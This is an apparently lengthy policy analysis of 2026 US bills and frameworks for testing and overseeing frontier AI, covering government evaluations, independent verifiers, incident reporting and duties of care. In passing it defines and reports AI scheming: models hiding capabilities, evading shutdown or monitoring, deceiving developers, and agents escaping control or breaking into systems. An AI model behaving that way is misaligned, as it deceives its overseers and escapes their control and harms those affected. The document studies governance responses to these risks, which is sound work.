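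Scheming behavior means behavior by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators", for example by hiding its capabilities or trying to get around a shutdown mechanism. This definition is narrower because it excludes ordinary errors. Scheming is also harder to test for, because an evaluator who sees a model fail a task has to work out whether the model was unable to do it or was hiding the ability. The definition also excludes a model that deceives only members of the public, unless they count as its operators.

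Laboratory tests are poorly suited to measuring the harms in the clause on civil liberties, competition and labor markets. A model's effect on employment, for example, depends on how many firms adopt it and how they use it, which a red team cannot observe before release. The clause also joins the three items with "and", so a literal reading would require all three to erode at once.

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods on broad objectives, can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system that could easily be modified to meet all three criteria also counts. Matching people in most domains is a lower bar than the term usually implies. In a release from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum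 for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), Daniel Colson, whose advocacy group, the AI Policy Network, supports the testing program, describes superintelligence as drastically exceeding human performance "along all dimensions". Under the bill's definition, the department might have to draw up nationalization options well before a system of the kind Colson describes seemed near.

Broad definitions cause limited harm in a bill that does not require models to pass its evaluations, because a developer does not break the law when its model has an adverse incident. The definitions would matter much more if Congress later copied them into a law that banned models for failing an evaluation.

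### What the text leaves out

Unlike the Romney group's bill, S. 2938 authorizes no money. The department would have to build a classified testing program within 90 days using funds Congress had already given it, or wait for a separate appropriation.

The bill also has no clause on trade secrets, although it would let the government request some of a technology company's most valuable files. General federal law restricts what officials can do with confidential business information, so developers would have some protection. But the bill adds no rules on where the department must store model weights, who may see them or when it must delete them.

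The bill gives developers no way to appeal a request they think is excessive. A developer might be able to sue under general administrative law, but the daily fine would be a strong reason to comply first. The bill contains no preemption clause.

### Senator Blackburn's copy

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, adopted the program almost unchanged in her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office included the program in an outline issued in December 2025. On 18 March 2026 she released the bill's full text as a discussion draft, which also covers children's safety, copyright and online platforms. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reported that the draft is nearly 300 pages long and gathers proposals from colleagues in both parties.

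Title VI of the draft text repeats S. 2938's developer duties, minimum fine, eight activities, 360-day plan and seven-year limit nearly word for word. It also keeps the broad definitions and, like S. 2938, sets no passing standard. It omits the opening statement of purposes.

According to the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, most of the act would take effect 180 days after enactment. This would probably fix the timing problem in S. 2938, because developers' duties would start after the department's 90-day deadline. Another title would give a firm legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests and studies advanced AI models. The draft would therefore support two federal testing bodies, one of them with compulsory powers.

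### Is the Energy Department the right tester?

Neither senator's statement on introducing S. 2938 explained why they chose the Energy Department. An earlier bill, Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski's Department of Energy AI Act of 2024, had made the case for the department in its findings. The department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, with decades of experience in advanced computing. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, runs classified computers for simulating them. ExecutiveGov reports that the 2024 bill would also have created an AI risk evaluation program at the department.

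Classified facilities matter because some tests require classified knowledge. An evaluator must know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model's advice on building one is correct, and private testing companies are generally not allowed to have that knowledge. The laboratories also have some experience testing AI. In April 2026, FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* described a platform, developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, on which utilities and grid operators can attack a model and measure how easily it leaks information or can be manipulated. This experience is relevant, but testing a grid operator's model for data leaks is very different from testing a frontier model for loss of control.

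The most detailed criticism came from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). The foundation was criticizing Blackburn's draft, but its objections to the testing program apply equally to S. 2938. It called the program an unfunded mandate that would duplicate CAISI, which already works with frontier developers and the national laboratories. It also objected to forcing developers to hand over weights, arguing that each additional copy gives foreign spies another target.

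The department's security record supports this worry. The foundation counts 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and notes that Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in the SolarWinds breach of 2020. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached the Kansas City plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. A breach of a business network does not show that the department's classified systems are unsafe. S. 2938 calls for classified testing but would not require the department to keep the weights on a classified system, so the objection applies mainly to the bill's lack of storage rules. Congress could address much of it by having the testers work on the developer's own servers, or by setting strict rules for any copy that leaves them.

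The foundation also prefers voluntary testing, but it combines the question of which agency has the best testers with the question of whether a developer may refuse. Congress could answer these separately, by giving compulsory powers to CAISI or by using the Energy laboratories in a voluntary scheme. The Future of AI Innovation Act takes the voluntary approach. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that the bill would have CAISI develop voluntary standards and use the national laboratories as testbeds. Blackburn is a sponsor of this bill too.

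Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, which Solender quotes, that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", and pointed to AI agents hacking into public websites and systems. This is a fair objection to letting developers evaluate themselves, but a weaker one to the foundation's position, which is that federal experts should do the testing with the developers' consent. The better argument for making testing mandatory is that developers with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse consent.

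Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported S. 2938 from the start, made an argument similar to the senators'. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that if AI companies are right that their products may surpass human intelligence, Congress needs to take federal oversight seriously. His group and the Alliance for Secure AI, another nonprofit, later backed both Blackburn's draft and the voluntary bill, so at least some supporters saw no need to choose between them.

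The case for having the Energy Department run evaluations is strongest for nuclear risks and weakest for matters such as labor markets, where weapons laboratories have no obvious advantage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wrote a House bill that covers only nuclear risks. Their *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or ATOMIC Act, is dated 27 July 2026 and would run its program through the National Nuclear Security Administration. Maloy told Deseret News (2026) that parts of the government already evaluate risks to classified nuclear information.

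The testers would look for models that produce sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards or behave deceptively, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Like S. 2938, the ATOMIC Act would require yearly reports to Congress and end the program after seven years. But it would apply only to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, and it includes protections for trade secrets, as KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports. It would also require "secure access" for evaluations, which could let the laboratories test a model without taking a copy of its weights.

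## What would the FRONTIER Act of 2026 require of developers?

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would have developers write their own safety plans and pay outside organizations to check them, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the government test models itself. Larger developers would have more duties. Any company that trains a frontier model would have to publish a report when it releases the model and tell the government about serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest would need a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the plan was good enough. No developer would need approval from the verifier or the government before releasing a model, although the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against one.

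### From the discussion draft to the bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after publishing a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the draft's binding duties applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act replaces that single threshold with two, one for "large" and one for "very large" developers, and counts spending on AI as well as revenue.

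The bill also has a different regulator from the draft. Verifiers would have reported to CAISI under the draft, according to the Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The bill would instead have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write the rules, receive the reports and license the verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official. The bill doesn't call for Senate confirmation, which the Romney group's bill required for the head of its review office.

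The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, incident reporting, independent verification and whistleblower protections for employees among the draft's requirements. The bill keeps all of these except the whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. This is slightly too strong, because the bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. But that would not help an employee who sees the company ignoring its safety plan before an incident occurs. The summary from Trahan's office also mentions no protection against retaliation.

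The changes won over some of the draft's critics. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan said she had worked with critics to address their concerns. Public Knowledge, a technology policy nonprofit, had objected to how much state law the draft would displace, but later backed the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing frontier AI, also had reservations about the draft. According to Capitol Releases, Purser called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its auditing provisions, but still wanted some improvements.

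### What every frontier developer would have to do

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained or started to train a frontier model. Under the bill's text, a developer's obligations depend on the compute used in training and on the developer's revenue and spending, although Saxena reported that they depend on what a system can do.

**Transparency reports.** A developer would have to publish a report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would have to include a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It would also have to cover each assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its safety framework, the results, and how far the developer used outside assessors.

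A substantial modification is a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. Giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. Internal use doesn't count either, so a developer could use a model for years without publishing a report on it.

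Smaller developers could disclose less. The report would have to describe risk assessments carried out under the developer's framework, but only large and very large developers would need to have one. A smaller company that had never assessed its model's risks could leave that part blank and still comply.

A developer may not knowingly make a false or misleading statement in the report, although the bill excuses statements that were reasonable and in good faith. The developer may redact trade secrets, details of its security and risk controls, and information that could endanger the public. It must explain each redaction and send the Under Secretary the full version. If a developer releases a model confidentially for security reasons, it may send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later.

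**Incident reports.** The bill has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or someone altering or stealing them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deception category excludes tests designed to provoke deception. To count as catastrophic, a risk must also involve the model helping someone develop or release a weapon with assistance that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

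The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control, whereas S. 2938 defines it very broadly. The Act's loss-of-control category also does not require an increase in catastrophic risk, as its deception category does, so a cautious developer might report every agent that exceeds its instructions while another reports almost nothing. The Under Secretary can require additional information in the reports by regulation, and could use that regulation to give examples of loss of control.

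The developer would have to report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so a developer could argue that telling law enforcement replaces its report to the Commerce Department. The drafters probably did not intend this, since it would leave the AI regulator uninformed in the most urgent cases.

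The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer. The reports would stay confidential, so the public might never learn which company had lost control of a model. Congress and the president would receive anonymized, aggregated information once a year, beginning by 1 January 2028.

### What large developers would add

A large developer has, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Within a year of enactment, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, it would have to publish a frontier AI framework covering all of its frontier models. The framework must explain how the developer:

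1. incorporates widely accepted standards and best practices for reducing risk
2. sets thresholds for deciding whether a capability could pose a catastrophic risk
3. assesses each model against those thresholds
4. reviews the results to decide whether to deploy the model or use it internally
5. uses third parties to assess the risk of crossing a threshold and the effectiveness of its mitigations
6. reviews and updates the framework, and decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
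7. protects unpublished model weights from unauthorized changes or transfer
8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
9. makes sure, through its internal governance, that staff implement the framework.

None of the nine elements covers what the developer does to reduce a risk once it finds one, although the fourth and fifth refer to "such mitigation". The drafters may have deleted an element without removing the references to it. The omission might not matter much, because the bill defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. The Under Secretary would also have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

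The developer must publish its framework, "implement" it and "comply with" it. A company that promised to keep a dangerous model off the market and then released it would be breaking federal law. However, it could weaken the promise first, because the bill allows a developer to make a significant change to its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The bill does not say that the justification has to be a good one. How far a developer could weaken its framework would depend on how strictly the Under Secretary wrote the minimum requirements.

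Large developers would also have to register, by filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would name the company, its offices, its contacts and its main owners, and would have to be renewed every year. A privately held developer would have to list everyone who owns at least 5% or did so in the past five years, while a public one would list only owners of 50% or more. The requirement resembles a license, except that the Under Secretary would have no power to turn a company down. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day.

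Every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepts, a large developer would have to submit a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. This is one of the few measures in the proposals so far that would regularly inform the government about models nobody outside the company can use, but the government would receive only a summary of the developer's own assessment.

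### The audit and the independent assessment

The bill includes two outside checks. In the yearly audit, a third party determines whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every audit by following it. In the assessment, an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal license, judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are adequate.

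| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large only |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are its framework and risk controls adequate? |
| Who does it | A competent third party; no license needed | A licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Limits on financial ties | Written into the bill | Mostly left to regulations |
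| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |

An auditor would examine whether the developer substantially complied with its framework, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other. The developer could pay for the audit, but the payment could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor access to the records, staff and systems it needs, but could insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies.

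The bill does not make clear whether officials would see the whole audit. The audit clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General a redacted report, but the general clause on redactions requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publishing. Courts often let a specific clause prevail over a general one, so a developer would have some argument for withholding the full version.

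Very large developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. They would have to meet all of the duties above and also retain an IVO, whose work would cover internal use of models as well as releases. The IVO could see unredacted material on request, subject only to narrow security rules set by the developer. It would have to describe in its report any material restriction the developer placed on its access.

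The July bill would require an IVO to assess a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations. The IVO could run its own tests on a model, or rely largely on the developer's tests if the Under Secretary approves that method. It would have to set out its benchmarks and methods when applying for a license. The Washington Examiner op-ed compared verification under the June draft to an independent crash test of the products themselves, which overstates what the July bill requires.

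The IVO's assessment and the audit also overlap. After each assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's view on whether the developer followed its framework, which the auditor also examines. The bill doesn't specify whether one organization could do both jobs for the same developer.

### What is an acceptable level of risk?

The IVO must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

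The natural reading is that a model passes if its expected benefit is larger than its expected harm from catastrophes. The expected benefit is the sum of the possible benefits, each multiplied by its probability, and the expected harm is the same sum for the possible catastrophes.

Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so it passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. The break-even chance is 1 in 200. No established method can reliably tell these probabilities apart for a kind of disaster that has never happened, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

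The test also sets no upper limit on risk, so a more useful model is allowed to be more dangerous. A model with expected benefits of $500 billion could carry a 4% chance of the same disaster and still pass. Supporters could reasonably reply that the word "ensure" calls for a margin of safety when the estimates are this uncertain, but the bill doesn't specify how large that margin should be.

A model could even pass without a cheap safeguard. In the 1-in-1,000 case, suppose a $100 million security upgrade would halve the risk, preventing $5 billion in expected losses, fifty times its cost. A developer that skipped the upgrade would fail a common economic test for negligence, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under the bill's definition, however, the level of mitigation is acceptable without the upgrade because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The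 IVO would not need to recommend the upgrade, because its report only has to list the corrective actions necessary to reach an acceptable level.

The bill doesn't settle what counts as a benefit, either. A developer's profits might count, or only benefits to the public. How beneficial a new model looks also depends on the baseline. It looks very beneficial compared with having no AI, but much less so compared with a safer model already on the market.

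Weighing benefits against risks is a normal way to regulate dangerous products. The Food and Drug Administration approves drugs with serious side effects if the drugs help patients enough, and a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk might stop frontier development altogether. But patients benefit from the drugs they take and can refuse them, while a catastrophe from an AI model could kill people who never used the model and gained nothing from it. This is a good reason to add a fixed ceiling on risk, or at least a duty to adopt cheap safeguards. The Under Secretary might be able to include such a rule in the minimum requirements for assessments, but a developer could argue that it went beyond the statutory definition.

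### Can the developer ignore the verifier?

The developer has 14 days after receiving an IVO's report to describe in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether these steps are enough. The developer must send the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report.

Section 5 sets fines for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access, missing these deadlines and misrepresenting material facts in the response to the Under Secretary, but not for failing an assessment. Suppose an IVO finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer proposes a partial fix, and the IVO's opinion is that the fix won't work. If the developer reports all of this honestly and on time, it seems to have met its duties.

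The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could close some of this gap. But the fines in section 5 apply to breaches of listed parts of the statute, and none of those parts clearly requires a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. If an IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order. Publicity is the main pressure on a developer to fix a serious weakness that isn't yet an emergency.

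Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, supports the bill but asked for a fuller range of government tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The request deserves some weight because Fathom is the model's main advocate. Letting the government order specific corrections, with a deadline and a right to appeal, would meet the request without requiring a license for every release.

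Most violations of the transparency and verification duties carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Attorney General can sue for the fine and for a court order to comply, and so can state attorneys general who opt in to receive the reports. A developer that barely qualifies as very large has average revenue of about $1.7 billion a year. A violation lasting a year could cost it $365 million, more than a fifth of that revenue. For a company with ten times the revenue, the maximum would be about 2%.

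### Licensing and revocation

An organization applying to become an IVO would have to send the Under Secretary a plan covering the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, how it would keep up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. If that condition is read strictly, no applicant could meet it, because an IVO can't force a developer to act.

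The regulations must require the Under Secretary to revoke a license on any of six grounds:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work
- a change compromises its independence
- models it has verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation
- technological change makes its methods obsolete
- it breaks its other duties under section 5.

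An exception to the fourth ground lets an IVO keep its license if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer failed to carry it out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to document problems. It might also lead them to fill their reports with minor warnings so they can point to one if something goes wrong later.

The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models it assessed. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost its computer systems in an AI-run cyberattack couldn't sue the IVO that assessed the model over property damage, even if the IVO had lied. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misstatements, but section 5 sets fines only for developers, so the main penalty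 an IVO would face is losing its license.

One argument for immunity is that a single disaster could cause more than $1 billion in damage, and few organizations would take on that liability for an assessment fee. But this argument doesn't require full immunity for property damage. A cap on damages would also let an IVO buy insurance, and the insurer would then have its own reason to check the quality of the IVO's work.

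### A calendar for one model

In a hypothetical example set in 2030, when all of the rules are in force, a very large developer trains and releases one model and later discovers that somebody has stolen the weights. Its IVO reports every April and October, and finds the developer's mitigation acceptable both times.

| Date | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Training begins. The developer needs a current registration. |
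| 31 March | The developer sends the Under Secretary its quarterly summary of risks from internal use. |
| 1 April | The IVO delivers its regular report while training continues. |
| 1 May | Staff start using the model, after the internal-use review in the developer's framework. |
| 1 September | The developer releases the model and publishes a transparency report. |
| 1 October | The IVO sends its next report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. |
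| 15 October | The developer's written response to the IVO is due. |
| 22 October | The IVO's opinion on that response is due. |
| 31 October | The developer's report to the Under Secretary is due, along with a public summary and redacted copy of the IVO's report. |
| 10 November, 9 a.m. | Security staff confirm the theft of the weights. |
| 13 November, 9 a.m. | The incident report is due. |
| 20 November | The IVO decides that its October finding is no longer valid. |
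| 27 November | The IVO's supplemental report is due, and it delivers the report that day. |
| 4 December | The developer's response to the supplemental report is due. |
| 11 December | The IVO's opinion on that response is due. |
| 18 December | The developer sends the response and the opinion to the Under Secretary. |

Further quarterly summaries would be due at the end of June, September and December. Each year, the developer would also have to undergo an audit, review its framework and renew its registration.

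In this example, the public has been using the model for a month when the first full IVO report after release arrives. The gap could be almost six months if the developer released the model just after a regular report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, and the IVO must issue a supplemental report if new capabilities undermine an earlier finding. These measures could catch a dangerous model sooner, but they don't guarantee an independent judgment before release.

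The wait would be longer when the law was new. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first available IVO was licensed, very large developers would have a year to retain one, and the IVO would then have up to six months to report. If everyone took the full time allowed, the first reports would arrive about two years after enactment, plus the time it took to license an IVO.

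### The market for verifiers

The bill relies on an auditing industry that does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this point about another federal proposal with similar audit requirements, stating that neither a "certified assessor ecosystem" nor the necessary evaluation methods existed, and that building them would take several years.

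The bill allows for this by delaying the assessment duty until an IVO is available. But the time limit for all very large developers starts when the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". If that IVO could take only one client and no other IVO were licensed within a year, every other very large developer would be in breach through no fault of its own. Starting each developer's time limit only when an IVO had room for it would fix the problem.

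IVOs could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, such as a laboratory that tests biological risks, which would let smaller organizations enter the market. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and their independence. These measures would help, but they wouldn't increase the number of experts. The people best qualified to assess a frontier developer often work for one, and the bill's requirement that IVOs be independent of the industry makes recruiting them harder.

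Fathom argues that competition among verifiers would improve their methods, and that writing one method into law would keep it from changing. But the developer chooses and pays its IVO. Credit rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could switch to a more generous agency. Section 5 doesn't limit how often a developer may change its IVO. It also lacks the explicit ban on result-dependent payments that applies to auditors, and it leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary.

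The bill includes some protections against lenient verifiers. A developer can't hide a bad report, because the Under Secretary receives it at the same time as the developer. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment to reproduce the findings, and revoke the license of an IVO whose verified models turn out to be inadequately protected. These safeguards are better than those that applied to the rating agencies, but they depend on a regulator with enough expertise to notice a bad assessment. The registration fee would cover only the cost of running the registry, so the Under Secretary would need other money to hire people with that expertise. Having the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers would address the conflict of interest more directly, but developers could no longer choose a verifier that suits their technology.

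### Trahan's November revision

Some of the bill's supporters asked for additions soon after its introduction. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam called for new language on containing AI systems and for a committee markup in September. None of the bill's nine framework elements specifically requires a developer to keep a model inside its test environment.

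Trahan released a summary of her updated bill in November and promised that the full text would follow, according to her statement carried by Targeted News Service. The text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would let stricter state laws stand. According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, it would also widen the duty to report incidents. Developers would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their successors largely on their own) and submit to audits of it.

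The July bill addresses recursive self-improvement only indirectly. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the developer's control. But a developer that concluded that using AI systems to design its next model posed no such risk might never have to tell the government how much of the design work those systems did. A disclosure rule would require the developer to report this regardless of its conclusion about the risk, and an audit would check the report.

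However, disclosure would not limit the practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of three frontier bills under discussion in early December, with no binding federal safety standards. The Act would still rely on IVOs to evaluate models, whereas one of the other two bills would use government testers.

An auditor would also need metrics for recursive self-improvement, which the Institute for Security and Technology lists among the tools that do not yet exist. Until those metrics exist, developers could at least disclose simpler facts, such as which decisions in building a new model are not reviewed by any employee, and an auditor could check those disclosures against the company's records.

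## What testing and duty-of-care rules did lawmakers propose in autumn 2026?

After AI agents escaped their developers' control in the summer, lawmakers proposed two main ways to go further than the FRONTIER Act. One was a duty of care, which would make developers legally responsible for taking reasonable precautions against catastrophe, and the other was compulsory testing by the federal government before a model's release. Few of the proposals had legal text. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Josh Gottheimer, with their co-sponsors, introduced bills, while Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative Pramila Jayapal released frameworks and Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar negotiated in private.

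### The Senate talks on a duty of care

In early September the three senators seemed close to a bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce one as early as the following week. They had published no text by 14 September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized what Reuters had learned from two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. The talks later collapsed, so press accounts are the main record of the terms. Those accounts call for some caution, because people inside a negotiation may describe the version they want.

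According to Stan, the bill would have covered only models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that have them. Developers would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge that decision in federal court. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report of 15 September, adds that the senators were debating whether the Secretary of Commerce could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

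This was a big change for Thune and Klobuchar, whose 2023 bill relied on self-certification.

Most of the other proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, list what a developer must do, so a developer can check most of its obligations in advance. A duty of care requires whatever a reasonable developer would do in the circumstances. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking ability in an environment with a known route to the internet. If the law lists specific requirements and doesn't mention network isolation, the company has broken no rule. But it has probably breached a duty of care, because the danger is obvious and the route is easy to close. The disadvantage of such a duty is that a careful developer may do everything it considers sensible and learn only later that a regulator or judge disagrees.

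Courts have long applied this standard in negligence cases. One way to apply it is with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this formula, a person is negligent for skipping a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

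For example, suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer $200 million in delayed sales and might prevent a disaster that would cost $50 billion. If the testing lowers the chance of the disaster by 1 percentage point, it prevents $500 million in expected losses, so the developer should do it. If it lowers the chance by only 0.1 percentage point, it prevents $50 million, and the developer may skip it. Like the FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk, Hand's formula depends on probabilities that nobody can yet estimate well.

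### What "reasonable" left unsettled

The negotiators could have let developers meet the duty of care by matching their competitors' practices, or let regulators and courts demand more. Courts have sometimes demanded more than common practice. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand's court held a tugboat owner liable for lost barges because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few owners supplied them at the time. The choice matters especially for frontier AI because, if only three companies are covered, a standard based on industry practice would let them largely set their own legal obligations.

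The press accounts also differ on which harms developers would have had to prevent. Stan refers to catastrophic risks, while the Deccan Chronicle refers more broadly to keeping AI tools from causing harm. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with the other two senators on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The duty, as he described it, might not have covered an agent that breaks into another company's computers, although such break-ins had alarmed Congress over the summer.

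The two reports also describe different obligations. One is a duty to design a product "with the goal" of preventing catastrophe, which a well-meaning but incompetent company could meet. The other is a duty to take reasonable steps, which is stricter because it depends on what the developer does, not just what it intends. This second duty also fits better with a power to demand proof.

But proof could mean a written explanation, the developer's own test results, or access for officials to run their own tests. A company can write a persuasive explanation of a weak safety program, so the Secretary would learn the most from letting officials run tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. According to Stan, the main dispute in the talks was over who would run the safety tests.

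The senators were also still discussing how much power the government would have to block a release. In the version Stan describes, the government would block the release first and the company would then sue. The model would presumably stay off the market during the case unless the judge suspended the order. Under ordinary administrative law, a judge reviewing an official's decision mostly asks whether the official considered the evidence and explained the result. A company would therefore struggle to win with only its own experts' opinion that the model was safe, unless Congress told courts to decide the question afresh.

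Anthropic pitched a draft bill to lawmakers in October. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The judge could grant one only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This would protect companies from a hasty or politically motivated order, but the public could keep using a dangerous model until the judge ruled. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

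### Jayapal's charters

Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposed a more demanding duty in her National AI Charter Act, which is a framework, not an introduced bill, despite its name. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the 1 October framework would give companies a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm. Under a literal reading, a company would breach this duty whenever such a harm occurred, however careful it had been, which lawyers call strict liability. Strict liability gives companies a reason to look for precautions regulators haven't thought of, but it also punishes them for accidents they couldn't reasonably have prevented.

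The duty would come with a licensing system modeled on the oversight of national banks. AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new National AI Charter Authority. Both approvals would last ten years. High-risk systems would also need to undergo tests in isolated government facilities and then receive federal approval before release. Executives would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

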